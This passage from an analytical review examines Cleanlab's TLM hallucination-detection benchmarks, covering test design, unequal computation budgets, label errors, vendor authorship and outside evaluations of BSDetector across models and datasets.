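Cleanlab later tested TLM on structured outputs, in which a model fills in named fields such as the date and total of an invoice. In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) used four datasets and outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report "25% greater precision/recall" for TLM than for LLM-as-a-judge and token probability, although they again measured AUROC. When they scored whole documents, TLM had the highest AUROC on every dataset for every model. It was also best at finding individual wrong fields, even compared with a judge that checked each field in a separate request.

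This success is weak evidence about RAG because the scoring method seems to have been quite different. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes a method called CONSTRUCT. The method's code is in the TLM repository, and the paper has the same invoice example and scores as the earlier article. CONSTRUCT sends five checking requests at once, each with different instructions, instead of sampling new answers and comparing them. Some requests ask for a score for the whole output, some for a score for each field, and others for a list of doubtful fields followed by a score for the whole output.

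To turn *n* field scores into a document score, CONSTRUCT uses their harmonic mean:

*S* = *n* / Σ(1/*S*ᵢ)

The harmonic mean gives low scores much more influence than an ordinary average does. For fields with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03, the ordinary average is 0.54 but the harmonic mean is about 0.10. That suits the task, since one wrong field makes the whole output wrong. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the other scores for the whole document.

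Cleanlab's tests on AI agents, which use tools and take several steps to complete a task, use a different measure, the reduction in incorrect answers. Lim and Mueller (2025), in *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, withheld any final answer with a TLM score below 0.8. The number of incorrect answers fell by 56.2% for the simplest agent and by 10.0% for one that both planned and reasoned at each step. But withholding half the answers at random would also remove about half the incorrect ones, along with about half the correct ones. The reductions therefore need to be read alongside the number of correct answers lost.

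*Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents* (Huang and Mueller, 2025) reports that failure rates fell by up to 50% on Tau²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms. In one version, the system passed a customer to a human as soon as any message from the agent scored below a threshold, and the failure rate covered only the customers who stayed with the agent. Huang and Mueller write that lower thresholds gave larger reductions, which is probably a mistake, since a lower threshold sends fewer doubtful cases to a human.

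In their other version, the agent handled every customer itself. When a message scored too low, the system gave the agent TLM's explanation of the problem, asked it to rewrite the message, and used the rewrite only if it scored higher. This raised the success rate in all three domains. It is better evidence that TLM's scores were useful, because the agent couldn't improve its results by handing over the hard cases. But the comparison is between agents with and without this correction step, so it doesn't show whether another detector would have helped as much.

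## How far the test design and outside research support the ranking

### Equal models, unequal computation

In the April 2025 study, TLM and LLM-as-a-judge ran on the same model, but TLM used much more computation. The judge makes one request per response, while BSDetector, as published, makes seven (five new answers and two self-reflection questions). Sardana and Mueller don't say which TLM preset they used, but the default would need at least nine requests.

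Neither RAG study gave the judge the same budget. That could matter a great deal, because averaging repeated scores can make a coarse judgement more precise. Suppose a judge scores every response either 4 or 5, giving a 5 on 90% of runs when the response is correct and on 60% of runs when it is wrong. Its AUROC would be 0.65 with one run per response and about 0.94 with the average of nine independent runs. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that misreads a passage once will often misread it again. Still, without a test with equal budgets, it is hard to know how much of TLM's lead comes from comparing new answers and how much from asking more often.

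### Grading faithfulness tools on correctness

RAGAS Faithfulness, HHEM and Lynx check a response against the retrieved text, but Cleanlab graded them on whether the response was correct. This mismatch matters less when the retrieved text contains the right answer. Sardana did adapt the Prometheus 2 rubric to each dataset.

TLM's own prompt also brings the two definitions closer. It included the instruction to answer "strictly based on the provided CONTEXT", so TLM's new answers should have stayed close to the passage too. The choice of definition therefore probably doesn't explain all of TLM's lead over the faithfulness tools. But a team that mainly wants to catch claims its documents don't support can't conclude from these tests that TLM would do this better than HHEM or Lynx.

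### Where the wrong answers came from

Four of the six datasets come from HaluBench, which Patronus AI released with Lynx. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), language models generated HaluBench's wrong answers by a process similar to the one used for HaluEval, an older collection for which ChatGPT wrote 35,000 hallucinated examples. A deployed RAG system's wrong answers are instead failed attempts to answer correctly.

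*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares detectors on four datasets, including the new TRIVIA+, a set of RAG responses that three models produced naturally and people then labelled. The table shows F1 scores for three of the detectors.

| Dataset | Wrong answers | SelfCheckGPT | LLM-as-a-judge | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
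| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.346 | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| Dolly (NC) | Natural | 0.667 | 0.651 | – |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.663 |

SelfCheckGPT is the closest of these methods to TLM. It samples three more answers and uses a natural language inference model to check for contradictions, but it has no self-reflection step. SelfCheckGPT and the judge both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these results.

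Some of the drop from HaluEval to the other datasets comes from differences in hallucination rate and passage length rather than in how the errors arose. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinations, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. HaluEval's passages are also much shorter, with a median of 321 characters against 2,800 in TRIVIA+. But these differences probably don't fully explain the fine-tuned detector's fall from 0.996 to below 0.7.

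The order of the methods changes too. SelfCheckGPT beats the judge on HaluEval but loses to it on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. One plausible reason is that a model asked to write a wrong answer can do so even for an easy question. The new answers that SelfCheckGPT samples for that question will mostly be right and contradict the wrong one. Natural errors tend to come from questions that models find hard, so the new answers may repeat them.

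If so, HaluBench may have favoured TLM over the judge, because TLM relies heavily on new answers. Cleanlab's results offer weak support for this. TLM won outright on two datasets, CovidQA and DROP, both from HaluBench, and tied with the judge for first place on FinQA, where the responses are GPT-4o's own. But the two also tied for first on FinanceBench, which is part of HaluBench. TRIVIA+ would be a good test of this idea, since it takes some of its questions from CovidQA and DROP.

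### Discarded datasets and label errors

Cleanlab used four of HaluBench's six datasets. It dropped the other two, HaluEval and RAGTruth, after finding many errors in their labels.

That is a sensible precaution, because a detector loses credit for catching a wrong answer that has been labelled correct. Random label errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so on average they don't change the ranking, but systematic errors can. When the TRIVIA+ researchers replaced their human labels with a language model's, the F1 of a language-model judge given a few examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while the fine-tuned detector's rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. The judge gained mostly by agreeing with the other model's labels.

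Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, give an example of labels bad enough to hide almost any difference between detectors. They graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with a standard automatic method that compares the wording of each answer with known right and wrong answers. Their four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia questions graded by a different method. They blame the TruthfulQA grading, which put the models' accuracy at about 60%, while published figures for models of that size are below 30%.

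Outside work also supports Cleanlab's doubts about RAGTruth. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,675 RAGTruth responses in *RT4CHART* and reported 1.68 times more hallucination cases than in the original labels. An earlier project had relabelled 408 responses and raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865.

This is only a partial check, because Yu and colleagues labelled faithfulness, not correctness, and used the new labels to test their own detector. Their work also doesn't cover the four datasets that Cleanlab kept. Sardana and Mueller give no error rate for those four and don't list the mistakes they found in the other two, so a reader can't tell whether they held all six to the same standard.

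### The average for Lynx

Sardana and Mueller's summary chart shows each detector's average performance across the six datasets, except that Lynx's average covers only FinQA and ELI5, the two that were not in its training data. The caption explains the omission.

But the averages are still not comparable, because Cleanlab had added FinQA and ELI5 as harder tests. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on the other four datasets and 0.7 on these two would average 0.83 across all six, but 0.70 if Cleanlab had scored it only on these two, as it did Lynx. TLM still does better than Lynx on FinQA and ELI5 alone, which is the fair comparison, but the chart may exaggerate the gap.

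### Authorship and citations

The paper version of the April 2025 study lists Sardana as its only author, with an address in the computer engineering department at San Jose State University. The version on Cleanlab's website adds Mueller, a Cleanlab co-founder. The paper links to code in Cleanlab's repository and credits the FinQA test data, hosted under Cleanlab's name, to Sardana. Sardana evidently worked with the company, but this doesn't establish whether Sardana was an employee. The paper has no conflict-of-interest statement, so someone who read only the paper could easily take it for an independent academic test.

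The articles also cite each other, which makes one company's series of tests look like agreement between several studies. Sardana and Mueller write that "one previous study" found TLM better than RAGAS and DeepEval, and that "another study" found it better than LLM-as-a-judge and token probabilities. The first is Cleanlab's RAG article of September 2024, and the second appears to be its article on GPT-4o and Claude from the same month. The updated RAG article cites the April 2025 study in return.

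A vendor's test can still be sound, and Cleanlab published code that lets others rerun the benchmark. The open version of TLM also makes outside testing easier, although its scores may differ from those of the hosted service.

### Outside tests of BSDetector and its parts

Four outside studies are relevant to the ranking, but none replicates it because none tested TLM. One tested BSDetector, and another tested its two main parts separately. The other two, the TRIVIA+ study and Mittal and Mittal, tested neither BSDetector nor its parts.

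Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested the parts in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. Both work for CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance company, and own stock in it, as they disclose in the paper. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, covering arithmetic, multiple choice and short factual answers, and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer them without retrieved documents. They sampled 15 more answers to each question.

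One of their scores is BSDetector's contradiction check without the exact-match term. Another is close to BSDetector's self-reflection step, with the same three options but only one question. They don't report a result for BSDetector as a whole.

Scores based on comparing sampled answers generally did much better than judges. On SVAMP, one of the arithmetic datasets, the best of these scores had an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemini's answers, while the best judge had 0.51, barely above chance. This supports Cleanlab's view that a single self-assessment is a poor detector. But here too the judge used one request while the sampling scores used 15, and the judge's score could take only three values. Bouchard and Chauhan also note that judges might do better with newer models or other prompts.

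They then combined the scores in a weighted average, much as BSDetector does, but tuned the weights on graded answers. They report that this combination typically beats its components, but their F1 results for Gemini are less clear. (F1 here measures how well a score identifies correct answers, not how well it catches errors.) The combination beat every individual score only on GSM8K, where it reached 0.62 against 0.58 for the next best. On the other five datasets, the best individual score matched or slightly beat it. The combination is still useful because a developer won't know in advance which individual score will be best, but unlike TLM, it needs graded examples from the application.

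Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested BSDetector itself in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, using five models on trivia, grade-school maths and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table gives BSDetector's AUROC, followed by that of the best other method, when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. They compared 16 methods in all on the four small models and seven on DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger.

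| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.723 / 0.717 | 0.347 / 0.547 | 0.627 / 0.703 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 / 0.858 | 0.372 / 0.640 | 0.757 / 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.450 / 0.815 | 0.444 / 0.630 | 0.527 / 0.606 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.528 / 0.836 | 0.514 / 0.680 | 0.474 / 0.614 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.582 / 0.573 | 0.810 / 0.690 | 0.448 / 0.554 |

BSDetector came first in four of the 15 comparisons and did worse than chance in six. Ou and colleagues put it in the third tier of their overall ranking for the small models, which also counted measures other than AUROC. Deg and EigV, which measure how closely a set of sampled answers agree, led that ranking.

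These results are weaker evidence against TLM than they may seem, because Cleanlab ran it on models far more capable than these small ones. BSDetector relies partly on a model's ability to check its own work, and Ou and colleagues found that methods of this kind did better with larger models, and better with Qwen3 than with Llama 3.2. The results for DeepSeek-V3 are therefore the most relevant. With that model, BSDetector led clearly on maths, but its small lead on trivia could be due to chance.

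Reasoning also made a large difference. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, BSDetector's AUROC rose from 0.347 to 0.927, the highest of any method. On TriviaQA, however, BSDetector scored 0.655 with reasoning, while the best method scored 0.846. Ou and colleagues' results therefore support BSDetector as a strong choice for some combinations of model and task, but not as the best method for all of them.

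### Whether a ranking carries over

Cleanlab's ranking is most useful to a developer if it holds for other models and other kinds of questions. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ranking of the scores they tested varied considerably between datasets. For example, the lowest probability among a response's tokens was an excellent signal on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, but among the weakest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

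In RAG, the length of the passages may also matter. On TRIVIA+, SelfCheckGPT with Claude had a slightly higher F1 than the judge when the context was under 1,000 characters (0.739 to 0.712), but the judge scored higher when it was over 5,000 characters (0.621 to 0.508). SelfCheckGPT is not TLM, so this doesn't show that TLM would also fall behind, but it suggests that someone with long documents should try a plain judge before paying for repeated sampling.

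Mittal and Mittal make the strongest claim about unstable rankings. They tested four detectors on two small models, compressed to run on phones and laptops, with 200 trivia questions per model. The method that came last for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.691, came first for Qwen2.5 3B, with 0.892. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, which they call an inversion.

The data are too limited to support that description. One model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and the other only 5, so each AUROC depends on very few correct answers, and the detectors' confidence intervals overlap heavily. Two random orderings of four detectors would disagree at least this strongly about one time in six.
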